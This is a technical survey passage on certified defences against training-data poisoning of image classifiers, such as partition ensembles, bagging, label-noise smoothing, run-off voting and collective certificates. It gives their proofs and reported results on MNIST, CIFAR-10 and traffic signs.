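Many semi-supervised algorithms process the unlabelled images again for every model they train, which would be very slow with 1,000 models. Levine and Feizi train one network on the unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of features, and all base classifiers share it. On MNIST, they train this network to predict how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they use SimCLR, which trains the network to recognise that two distorted copies come from the same picture. For these two datasets, each base classifier is only a linear classifier on the shared features.

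Because the images are trusted, SS-DPA can also form partitions in a better way. It sorts all the images and assigns them to partitions in turn, which makes the partitions equally large. In DPA, a single inserted image would shift all later ones to different partitions, but the attacker cannot insert images in SS-DPA. Equal sizes help because accuracy usually grows more slowly as examples are added. Compared with 50 examples, having 40 therefore lowers a base classifier's accuracy more than having 60 raises it. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, assigning the sorted images in turn gave a median radius of 645, compared with 606 for hashing. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the figures were 392 and 387.

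The radius formula stays the same, but r now counts label flips. The proof changes only in its first step, where r flips affect at most r partitions because a flip leaves the image in its partition. The theorem assumes that no image occurs twice with different labels. Levine and Feizi show how to handle such duplicates by treating all labels of an image as a single unit.

| Dataset | k | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median radius in label flips |
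|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

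The medians of 25 with 50 partitions are slightly too high to be certified radii. A unanimous vote of 50 gives a radius of 25 only for the class with the smallest index. For every other class the radius is 24, because a class with a smaller index would win a tie. Levine and Feizi may have reported the smallest attack size at which certified accuracy is below 50 percent, which is one more than the largest size certified for half of the images.

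On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA certifies a median of 392 label flips, more than twice the 175 of the earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which smooths over random label noise. Both methods use linear classifiers on SimCLR features, so most of the improvement probably comes from the vote over partitions. On MNIST, SS-DPA has a median of 645 flips and a clean accuracy of 94 percent, while the earlier method has a median below 200 and a clean accuracy below 60 percent. The MNIST comparison is less even because Rosenfeld and colleagues used only 30 simple statistical features, while Levine and Feizi used a trained network.

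### What trust in the images buys

The DPA and SS-DPA tables use different units, but their results for label flips are comparable. A flip counts as two in symmetric difference, but DPA assigns examples to partitions by the sum of their pixels, so a relabelled example stays in the same partition and the flip can change only one vote. DPA's median of 9 on CIFAR-10 therefore also holds for nine label flips. SS-DPA withstands 392, and since equal partition sizes account for only about five of these, almost all of the increase comes from the shared features.

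With shared features, each classifier loses less accuracy as the number of partitions, k, increases. At 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each linear classifier trains on 50 labels and is 76 percent accurate, compared with 23 percent for a network trained only on 50 images. With 50 or 250 partitions, the median radius practically equals the ceiling, so the defender can increase k and lose very little clean accuracy. On MNIST, where a few examples suffice even without shared features, the features raise the median radius only from 509 to 645.

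In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi classified the digits 1 and 7 using as many partitions as training images, 13,007, so each base classifier had a single label. They first split the images into two clusters by similarity, without using the labels. A base classifier gives the test image the label of its one training image if both are in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The majority vote is correct on 95.5 percent of the test images, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8 percent of the training set. Rosenfeld and colleagues report results for up to 2,000 flips on this task, with a certified accuracy below 70 percent at 2,000. In Levine and Feizi's test, clustering already separates the digits, so the labels are needed only to determine which cluster contains the 1s.

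Trusted data can help in the same way when the poisoned part is not a label. Gosch and colleagues defend against attacks on a graph's links by using trusted node features to add plausible links to each partition. For attacks on labels, they spread the few known labels in a partition along trusted links and then use a network to label more nodes. Both methods use only trusted data and the contents of one partition, so a poisoned object still affects just one vote.

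If the attacker can insert or alter images, the SS-DPA certificate no longer applies. A single poisoned image can influence the shared features and through them all k base classifiers, so SS-DPA cannot certify even a smaller radius. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that requires control of only 0.1 percent of the unlabelled data, or 50 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. The attack exploits algorithms that guess labels for the unlabelled examples and then train on those guesses. SimCLR does not do this, so the attack's success does not carry over directly to SS-DPA. Trusting the images is reasonable for a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. A company that collects both images and labels from the web has to rely on DPA, which has a median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10.

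## Bagging: random subsamples and certificates with a confidence level

DPA places each training example in exactly one partition. In bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, each base classifier trains on its own random subsample, so an example may be used by several classifiers or by none. A worst-case guarantee requires small subsamples, so Jia and colleagues, whose work was concurrent with DPA, train each classifier on very few examples and prove how much poisoning the classifiers' vote can then withstand.

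### The algorithm

1. Draw m training examples uniformly at random with replacement, so that the same example can come up twice.
2. Train a base classifier on them.
3. Repeat both steps until there are N base classifiers.
4. For a test input x, each base classifier votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

The proof allows the training algorithm to be random, so it needs no hash function, sorted data or fixed seeds. It applies to an idealised version of the vote. Let p₁ be the probability that a classifier trained on a fresh subsample votes for the winning class at x, and p₂ the same probability for the runner-up. The probability gap is Δ = p₁ − p₂. With 60,000 examples and m = 100 there are about 10⁴⁷⁸ possible subsamples, so nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, and the N models serve only to estimate them. The idealised vote is a form of randomized smoothing,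 which predicts the most probable output under deliberate randomness.

### How far poisoning can shift the vote

Suppose the attacker alters r of the n training examples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n. The m draws are independent, so a whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Such a subsample is equally likely before and after the attack and produces the same votes. Only the remaining share,

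a = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m,

can vote differently.

To find the worst case, Jia and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the smallest probability an event can have under one distribution when its probability under another is known. The event that reaches this minimum consists of the outcomes whose probability under the known distribution is highest relative to the other. Here the outcomes are subsamples, and the event is a vote for the winner. In the worst case, all the subsamples that can occur only before the attack, because they contain the original version of an altered example, voted for the winner, and all those that can occur only afterwards, because they contain the altered version, vote for the runner-up. The winner's probability is then p₁ − a and the runner-up's is p₂ + a, so the prediction cannot change if Δ > 2a.

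Insertions and deletions also change the size of the dataset from n to n′. Let s be the number of examples the attacker leaves untouched.

1. Before the attack, a share (s/n)^m of the subsamples contains only untouched examples. In the worst case, these carry only p₁ − 1 + (s/n)^m of the winner's probability.
2. Each particular subsample had probability 1/n^m and now has probability 1/n′^m. What the winner keeps is therefore multiplied by (n/n′)^m, and so is the runner-up's p₂.
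3. After the attack, a share 1 − (s/n′)^m of the subsamples contains a new or altered example. In the worst case, they all vote for the runner-up.

The winner stays ahead if

(n′/n)^m − 2(s/n)^m + 1 < Δ.

A certificate of radius r requires this inequality to hold for every n′ from n − r to n + r, with s = max(n, n′) − r. (The full theorem also subtracts a rounding term from Δ, but that term is far too small to matter here.) The radius uses the bagging count, in which each alteration adds one.

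If the attacker uses only one kind of change, the inequality can be solved for r. The last column gives the largest r for n = 60,000, m = 100 and Δ = 0.9.

| Attacker's changes | Condition | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| alterations | r < n(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/m)) | 357 |
| insertions | r < n((1 + Δ)^(1/m) − 1) | 386 |
| deletions | r < n(1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/m)) | 1,365 |

For alterations, 1 − Δ/2 is 0.55, and its hundredth root is about 0.99404. Subtracting this root from 1 and multiplying by 60,000 gives 357.6, so the radius is 357 examples. These examples make up 0.6 percent of the training set, but 45 percent of subsamples contain at least one of them.

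Deletions do the least harm because they can remove votes for the winner but cannot create votes for the runner-up. Insertions create votes for the runner-up, but they dilute all the old votes equally, so the attacker cannot target the winner's. An alteration can do both, removing votes for the winner and creating votes for the runner-up. At every radius small enough to certify, using only alterations does the most harm, so the first row also applies to an attacker who combines all three. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the certified-accuracy curves for alterations and for mixed attacks coincide.

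### Estimating the probabilities from N models

The defender knows only how the N models voted, so p₁ and p₂ must be bounded from the vote counts. For the winner, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound, the value of p₁ at which a count at least this high would occur with a chosen small probability, called the error allowance. The bound exceeds the true p₁ with at most that probability. The same method gives an upper bound on each rival's probability. For p₂, Jia and colleagues use the largest of the rivals' bounds, or 1 minus the winner's lower bound if that is smaller. If the bounds for the winner and runner-up overlap, the algorithm abstains.

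With a single test input, the algorithm splits the allowed error probability α equally among the classes. Training N new models for every test input would take far too much computation, so the algorithm uses the same N models for all e test inputs. An unlucky set of subsamples can therefore distort many estimates at once. To account for this, the algorithm allows each input an error probability of only α/e. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the e radii is wrong is then at most α, however strongly the errors are correlated.

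With α = 0.001, ten classes and 10,000 test inputs, each bound has an error allowance of 10⁻⁸. This small allowance only slightly raises the number of votes the winner needs. Suppose 1,000 models vote and all votes against the winner go to one rival. To certify a gap of 0.9, the winner needs about 975 votes if the models are used for one test input, and about 985 if they are used for 10,000.

The allowance covers bad luck in the defender's draws, so the attacker must not be able to predict them. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 examples from 60,000, an example appears in 1.7 subsamples on average, but about 100 examples appear in seven or more. About half of the models are trained on at least one of these 100. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could alter only these examples and control about half of the votes, even though the certificate may cover several hundred alterations. The theorem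 would still hold for the idealised vote, but the 1,000 models would no longer be a fair sample of it.

Chen and colleagues analyse bagging with the subsamples held fixed. Any guarantee based only on the subsamples and votes must then cover fewer poisoned examples than the size of the smallest set of examples at least one of which appears in more than half of the subsamples. They also object that a random procedure can give different answers for the same input without any attack, and they require subsampling and training to be reproducible. Their variant, hash bagging, limits how many models any one example can affect.

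### No larger radius without knowledge of the learner

Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is the largest that can be certified from the two probability bounds without assumptions about the base learner. For any larger r, they construct a base learner that satisfies the bounds and a dataset with r poisoned examples on which the winning class loses or ties. The theorem ignores rounding and requires that the two bounds sum to at most 1 and that the remaining probability can be split among the other classes without any of them exceeding the runner-up's bound.

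The proof uses an artificial learner that votes for the winner whenever its subsample contains an example the attacker will remove, and for the runner-up whenever it contains one of the attacker's new examples. A neural network trained on 100 digits is unlikely to behave like that, so a bagged ensemble, like a DPA ensemble, probably withstands more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. Proving this requires information about the learner. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use such information for partition ensembles of neural networks under label poisoning.

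### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, with m = 100 and N = 1,000, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1 percent when an attacker can insert, delete or alter up to 100 training examples. With 100 poisoned examples, 15 percent of the subsamples contain at least one, so certifying a digit requires a probability gap above 0.31.

As with larger partitions in DPA, a larger m raises accuracy without an attack but makes certified accuracy fall faster as r grows. Training more models raises certified accuracy by tightening the estimates, while the choice of α has little effect on it.

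Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two older certified methods, using only the digits 1 and 7. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging with m = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95 percent, while differentially private training and a smoothing method that randomly flips pixels and labels both had zero. The test was hard on the smoothing method because its certificate is measured in changed pixels and labels. To convert that number into whole examples, the researchers divided it by 785, the number of pixels in a digit plus its label. Bagging was also faster, because both older methods need many models trained on the full dataset.

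On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used m = 500 when they trained networks from scratch, which limits the certified radius to 69 even if every possible subsample leads to the same prediction. They then switched to transfer learning, in which a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection turns each photograph into a list of features, and the base classifiers learn only from these features. This allowed m = 100, which raises the limit to 345. They published their results only as curves, which show a large gain in certified accuracy.

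As with the shared features in SS-DPA, the gain depends on trusted data. Here, the assumption is that nobody has poisoned the ImageNet network. The certificate covers only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Ceilings at equal data per model

The limits of 69 and 345 follow from the condition Δ > 2a. A probability gap cannot exceed 1, so a certificate requires a < 1/2, which means that more than half of the subsamples must be free of poison. Solving (1 − r/n)^m > 1/2 gives

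r < n(1 − 2^(−1/m)) ≈ n ln 2 / m.

Disjoint partitions of m examples each give k = n/m models and a certified radius of at most k/2 = n/(2m). With equal data per model, bagging's maximum radius for insertions is about 1.4 times as large, because its factor is ln 2, or about 0.69, instead of 1/2. For alterations the ratio is twice as large, because each alteration counts as two changes in the partition radius. The table shows the maximum radii for n = 60,000 and m = 100, which gives 600 partitions.

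| Attacker's changes | Bagging | Disjoint partitions |
|---|---|---|
| insertions | 417 | 300 |
| label flips, with a hash that ignores labels | 414 | 300 |
| alterations of whole examples | 414 | 150 |

Bagging does better against insertions and label flips because several poisoned examples can fall in the same subsample. With 414 altered examples, a random subsample contains 0.69 of them on average, but about half of the subsamples contain none because some contain two or more. The proof for partitions must cover the case where no two poisoned examples share a partition, so 300 of them can affect 300 of the 600 models. An altered example can also affect two partitions in DPA, whereas in bagging it replaces the original in the same subsamples.

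These ceilings assume infinitely many models. With N = 1,000 models, α = 0.001 and 10,000 test inputs, even a unanimous vote proves a gap of only about 0.96, which lowers the ceiling for alterations from 414 to 393.

### Why the published medians favour partitions

Levine and Feizi observe that bagging's median certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than DPA's. Part of the difference comes from the choice of m. DPA's best median on MNIST, 509, is for an ensemble with 20 examples per partition. With m = 100, no bagging certificate against mixed attacks can reach 509, however good the models are. The bagging and DPA experiments also used different networks. DPA's 509 is measured in symmetric difference, where altering one example counts as two changes, so it covers only 254 alterations.

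The more general reason is estimation error. Levine and Feizi compare the two kinds of vote for 200 label flips in an MNIST-sized dataset, with 50 labels per model. The flips affect 15.4 percent of random subsamples and at most 16.7 percent of partitions. The prediction is safe if the gap in vote share is more than twice the affected share, so random subsampling lowers the required gap only from 0.333 to 0.308. The error from estimating the vote with a realistic number of models is far larger than this reduction.

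Suppose models trained on 50 examples each vote 65 to 35 percent for the correct digit. With 1,200 partitions, the vote gap is 360, which certifies about 180 label flips. Bagging with infinitely many models would certify 194. But if 1,000 models vote 650 to 350 and are used for 10,000 test inputs, the proven gap is about 0.13 instead of 0.30, and the radius falls to about 80. This loss is small for nearly unanimous votes and large for close ones, so it matters most on difficult data such as CIFAR-10. Training more models reduces the loss, but halving the error takes about four times as many.

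Disjoint partitions are therefore usually the better choice against label flips when the training budget is limited, and their certificates hold with certainty. Bagging has an advantage if the attacker can alter whole examples, if the votes are nearly unanimous, or if there is enough compute to train many thousands of models.

### Label smoothing

Rosenfeld and colleagues also certify the most probable output under deliberate randomness, but they keep every training example and flip each label independently with probability q. The prediction at x is the label that a classifier trained on these noisy labels is most likely to give. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the noise largely hides the difference.

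For two classes, the certificate uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

1. Take two sets of labels that differ in r places. After random flipping, each of these places contributes (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) to the divergence between the two noisy versions, and all other places contribute nothing.
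2. Let p be the probability of the winning label. To bring it down to 1/2, the divergence must be at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that shows heads with probability p.
3. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

More noise makes the denominator smaller, so a given p certifies more flips. It also makes the classifiers worse, which lowers p.

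To certify 100 flips with q = 0.3, this formula requires the probability of the losing label to be below about 10⁻³⁰. Sampling cannot establish this, because it would take on the order of 10³⁰ trained models. Rosenfeld notes that even the thousands of samples smoothing normally needs are infeasible if each one requires training a classifier from scratch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Let X be the matrix of training features, y the vector of labels (0 or 1), and h(x) the features of the test input. The fitted score at x can be written as

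Σ αᵢyᵢ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x),

and the classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights α do not depend on the labels, so one calculation serves for all possible noisy labels. Under random flipping, the score is a sum of n independent random terms. A Chernoff bound, a standard tool for such sums, limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of 1/2:

P(Σ αᵢyᵢ ≤ 1/2) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · Π E[e^(−tαᵢyᵢ)].

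Minimising over the single number t is fast. One minus the result is a lower bound on p, which goes into the formula for r. The certificate holds with certainty, like DPA's, and takes little more time than ordinary classification. The features must not depend on the labels, since flipped labels could otherwise corrupt them. The researchers therefore learned the features for the digits 1 and 7 from the other eight digits.

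The table gives certified accuracy on these two digits, with 13,007 training labels. The last row shows an undefended network's accuracy under an actual attack. A classifier that always answers with the same digit would be right about half the time.

| Noise q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
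| 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| Undefended | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |

Harder datasets tolerate less noise. On CIFAR-10, the best reported setting was q = 0.012, which gave a certified accuracy of 62 percent at 100 flips and 45 percent at 200. On Dogfish, it was q = 0.0001. The defended classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3 percent at 23 flips, the number of flips that had defeated the undefended classifier. On the IMDB film reviews, the certificate was barely useful, because certified accuracy was 54 percent at 100 flips out of 25,000 labels, and always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.

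The closed form also understates how many flips the method can certify. Calculating the worst case exactly certifies about twice as many for the same p, but requires a table that takes a lot of computation to build. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier on the digits 1 and 7, its accuracy stayed less than 10 percentage points above the certified curve, so the certificate could not be much tighter on that task.

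Random label flipping has a disadvantage compared with subsampling because the learner cannot distinguish flipped labels from unflipped ones. A subsample contains few labels, but the defender has not corrupted any of them. Levine and Feizi describe the same effect for attacks on test images. On ImageNet, blanking out random pixels certified the median image against 16 altered pixels, while replacing them with random values certified it against one.

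*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines both kinds of randomness by drawing a random subsample, then adding noise to its labels, its features and the test input. The procedure is the same as bagging except for the noise, which makes the Neyman-Pearson argument very difficult because every noisy dataset could have come from a vast number of different subsamples. Rose and Oprea instead bound the difference between the two distributions with f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their certificates cover an attacker who alters examples but does not insert or delete any.

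## Larger certificates from better vote counting and from knowledge of the base learner

In deep partition aggregation (DPA), k models train on disjoint partitions, and the certified radius is about half the vote gap. The proof assumes that each poisoned example can control a whole model, that this model had voted for the winning class, and that its vote moves to the runner-up. Certified accuracy assumes an even stronger attacker, who can poison different examples for each test input. Since 2022, researchers have replaced several of these assumptions with quantities that the defender can compute. Unless stated otherwise, the radii below count insertions and deletions, so an alteration counts as two changes.

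### Sharing examples among models

An attacker against DPA can use every poisoned example against a model that voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* partly limits this by training models on overlapping data. Besides k, Finite Aggregation has a second parameter d, the spreading degree.

1. A hash function sorts the training examples into kd small buckets.
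2. A fixed rule sends each bucket to d of the kd models, so that every model receives d buckets. In the experiments, the models stand in a circle and bucket j goes to the models at d fixed distances from position j.
3. The kd models vote, with the same tie rule as in DPA.

Each model trains on n/k examples on average, as in DPA with k partitions, and base accuracy was practically the same in the experiments. An inserted or deleted example also reaches the same share of the models, 1/k. The two methods are identical when d = 1. For larger d, the attacker can no longer choose models individually. Poisoning a bucket reaches all d models that train on it, and some of them may already have voted against the winner.

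To turn this into a certificate, let c be the predicted class and c′ a rival. Taking over a model shrinks the gap n(c) − n(c′) by 2 if the model voted for c, by 1 if it voted for some third class, and by 0 if it already voted for c′. Add these numbers over the d models that share bucket j, and call the sum w(j). The prediction withstands r insertions or deletions if, for every rival,

(sum of the r largest w(j)) ≤ n(c) − n(c′) − τ(c′),

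where τ(c′) is again 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. No w(j) can exceed 2d, which is the value that DPA's reasoning would assign to every bucket. For the same votes, the finer count therefore never gives a smaller radius.

The paper illustrates this with a picture of a cat. Of six DPA models, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied at two votes each. In the second case, d = 2 and twelve models vote in the same proportions. Each bucket feeds two neighbouring models, and the models vote in the order cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, repeated once, so each bucket affects only one cat vote. At worst, one poisoned example turns a cat and a deer (or a bird) into two dogs, and cat still wins by five votes to four. This advantage over DPA depends on the order of the votes, because if two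 neighbours had both voted for cat, poisoning their shared bucket could have produced a tie at four votes each.

With d = 32, certified accuracy rose above DPA's by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the median certified radius rose from 9 to about 10. The finer count enlarged the radius for 38 percent of the test images, in most cases by a single example. On MNIST, where radii are in the hundreds, it enlarged 58 percent of them, by 18 on average. More votes also make ties rarer, which helps at radii near the maximum. On the traffic signs with k = 50, certified accuracy at r = 24 rose from 14.3 to 17.6 percent. With k = 50 and d = 32, the defender must train 1,600 networks instead of 50.

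As d grows without limit, Finite Aggregation becomes a form of bagging in which each example enters each model's training set with probability 1/k, independently of the rest. Bagging's certificate uses only an estimated vote gap, whereas Finite Aggregation's certificate uses exact vote counts and takes into account which models share data. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why partitions do better than bagging in published results. At 10 insertions, DPA certifies more than 46 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the bagging methods certify fewer than 40 percent. At 20 insertions, the figures are about 34 percent and less than 25 percent.

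### A second vote between the top two

A model that votes for neither the winner nor the runner-up adds nothing to the gap between them. But a neural network computes a score for every class, so the model usually still scores one of the two higher. For example, a model that votes for deer may score cat above dog. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to add a second round of voting. The first round is the ordinary vote. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher, and the winner of that round is the prediction.

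Suppose 100 models vote 45 for cat, 25 for dog, 15 for deer and 15 for bird, and cat wins all ties. The plain certificate has a radius of 10. If 20 of the 30 models that voted for deer or bird rank cat above dog, the second round between cat and dog ends 65 to 35, and an attacker must poison 16 models for dog to win it.

That figure is not yet a certificate, because the attacker also has other options. To change the prediction, he has to succeed in one of two contests:

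- He can keep the winner out of the second round. Two other classes must then overtake it in the first.
- He can let the winner into the second round and defeat it there. The class that does so must itself have reached the second round.

The certificate finds a lower bound on the cost of each and uses the smaller one. For the first contest, note that a model switched from cat to dog closes the gap to dog by two votes but the gap to deer by only one. The two gaps together shrink by at most 3 per poisoned example. Rezaei and colleagues compute the minimum number f of poisoned examples from the two gaps g₁ and g₂ (with one added wherever the winner would win a tie) by the recursion

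f(g₁, g₂) = 1 + min{ f(g₁ − 1, g₂ − 2), f(g₁ − 2, g₂ − 1) },

which stops when either gap is at most 1, where f is half the larger gap, rounded up. In the example, knocking out cat takes 18 poisoned examples, four to promote dog and 14 to promote deer.

To change the result of the second round, the attacker may prefer to replace cat's opponent. Deer might get more votes than dog in a direct comparison with cat, so pushing deer past dog in the first round could help the attacker, even though this takes no votes from cat. For every possible opponent, the certificate therefore computes how many poisoned examples it takes to overtake the runner-up in the first round and how many it takes to beat the winner in the second. The same poisoned examples may do both, so only the larger number counts. If cat beats deer and bird at least as clearly as it beats dog, the smallest successful attack in the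 example takes 16 poisoned examples, and the radius is 15 instead of 10.

The second round requires no additional training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on the traffic signs. The gains are largest at large radii. At small radii, the run-off can slightly lower certified accuracy because it also counts models whose ranking of the two finalists is close to a guess. With 100 partitions of the traffic signs, for instance, certified accuracy at r = 5 fell from 46.16 to 46.09 percent.

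Combining the run-off with a boosted form of DPA, which an anonymous reviewer proposed, gives much larger gains of 12 to 27 points over Finite Aggregation. Boosted DPA trains d networks on each partition with different random seeds and averages their scores to produce that partition's single vote. Averaging makes each vote more reliable, and the same certificate applies because poisoning one partition still changes only one vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

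| Method | Training cost | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 1 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA | 16 | 61.0% | 50.9% | 39.3% | 26.0% |
| Boosted DPA | 32 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
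| Boosted DPA with run-off | 32 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last two rows differ by less than one point, so nearly all of the 27-point gain at r = 20 comes from training 32 times as many networks rather than from the run-off.

The jump from 16 to 32 networks per partition is also odd. It adds 21 points at r = 20, whereas the same doubling on the traffic signs adds less than one, and going from 8 to 16 networks on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions adds about a fifth of a point. Averaging usually brings diminishing returns, so I would not rely on the 27-point figure. The gains of about 13 points on MNIST and the traffic signs, with 16 networks per partition, look more typical of boosting.

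The plain run-off is the better choice for a defender with a fixed amount of computing power. It matches Finite Aggregation with d = 32 at r = 15 and beats it at r = 20, with one thirty-second of the training. With 250 partitions, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one graphics processor to train the DPA models and 47.3 hours to train those for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

### One poisoned dataset for all test inputs

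An attacker who wants to cause errors on many test inputs has to do it with a single poisoned dataset. Suppose five models, A to E, each trained on its own partition, classify three test inputs into two classes. The winning class gets its votes from A, B and C on the first input, from C, D and E on the second, and from A, B and D on the third. Each vote is 3 to 2, so one poisoned example can overturn any one of the three predictions, and pointwise certified accuracy at r = 1 is zero. But no model belongs to all three majorities, so at least one prediction stays the same whichever model the attacker poisons.

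Chen and colleagues calculate this effect for a whole test set with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For a partition ensemble, each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker takes it over and 0 if not, and at most r variables may be 1. For each test input, the program removes the poisoned models' votes from the winner and gives each rival a vote for every poisoned model that had not already voted for it. It finds the choice of r models that maximises the number of inputs on which some rival now wins. The certified collective robustness is the number of test inputs minus this maximum. Restricting the program to correctly classified inputs gives a guaranteed accuracy instead.

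The program still makes the worst-case assumption that a poisoned model can output any class on every input. Under that assumption, it is exact given the votes and the training subsets. Solving it is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the maxima. The sum is a valid bound because an attacker who can choose a different attack for each group can do at least as much damage as one who must use the same attack on all of them. With one input per group, the sum is the pointwise certificate. With a limit of about two seconds of computing time per input, splitting usually gave better bounds on the image datasets than trying to solve the whole problem and running out of time.

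With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, collective certificates raise the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6 to 61.5 percent at r = 5 and from 47.1 to 51.1 percent at r = 10, compared with pointwise ones. The pointwise certificates overstate the number of correct predictions that a single attack can change, and at r = 10 the collective bound on that number is about 18 percent lower. The Finite Aggregation paper checked every possible poisoned bucket at r = 1, where doing so was feasible. For plain DPA with the same number of partitions, the difference was less than one point (67.9 against 68.8 percent).

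For a single input, the collective guarantee adds nothing to the pointwise certificate. In the example with five models, the defender knows that one of three predictions will survive, but not which one. The guaranteed number also applies only to one particular set of test inputs.

Chen and colleagues' hash bagging limits how many models an attacker who knows the subsamples can affect with one example. If each model trains on m examples, a hash function divides the n training examples into about n/m partitions, one per model. If the defender wants more models, a second hash function divides the whole training set again, and each further hash function does the same. For each hash function, inserting or deleting an example then affects one model, and altering an example affects at most two.

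With 50 models trained on 1,000 examples each on CIFAR-10, hash bagging coincides with DPA, so it has the 58.6 percent pointwise certified accuracy at r = 5 given above. Ordinary bagging with fixed subsamples has zero. Chen and colleagues found that adding models beyond the first hash function slightly lowered the collective robustness. With several independent hash functions, the proof has to allow an inserted example to hit any combination of models, one per function, so the attacker can again choose only models that voted for the winner. Overlapping training sets help in Finite Aggregation because it restricts the attacker to kd fixed groups of models.

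### Counting the flips that each model withstands

All the methods so far treat a model as lost once it has seen one poisoned example. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, drops this assumption for attackers who only flip labels. It needs to know, for each model i and each class c, the smallest number of flips in partition i that makes the model vote for c. Given these costs, the attacker's problem is a shopping list. Against a chosen rival, he can do one of the following with each model:

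- A model that voted for the winner can stay as it is, move to the rival, which closes the gap by 2, or move to whichever other class is cheapest, which closes it by 1.
- A model that voted for a third class can stay or move to the rival, which closes the gap by 1.
- A model that already votes for the rival needs no attention.

The attacker wants the selection that closes the gap with the fewest changes to the training data. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and standard dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to k² for each rival. The calculation only has to require that the rival overtakes the original winner. If a third class is ahead at that point, promoting that class takes no more changes, and the search over all rivals will find it. The certified radius is one less than the smallest number of changes needed for any rival.

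Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 between two classes, and the winner would win a tie. The attacker has to change three of the winner's votes, so the plain certificate covers two flips. If changing each of those votes takes 20 flips, the attacker needs 60, and the certified radius is 59.

The hard part is computing the costs. The researchers do this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to a network. It is the average, over random starting weights, of the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. As a network becomes infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel classifier with this fixed similarity function Q. A soft-margin loss gives a support vector machine, and a regularised squared error gives kernel regression. Since Q depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, the attacker cannot change it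 by flipping labels.

A support vector machine normally gives each training example a weight αᵢ between 0 and a constant C, and these weights do depend on the labels. They stop doing so when the regularisation is strong enough, that is, when

C · Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training example i.

Under this condition, raising any αᵢ never worsens the training objective, whatever the labels are, so all the weights can sit at their upper limit C. The prediction is then the sign of

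Σ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, x).

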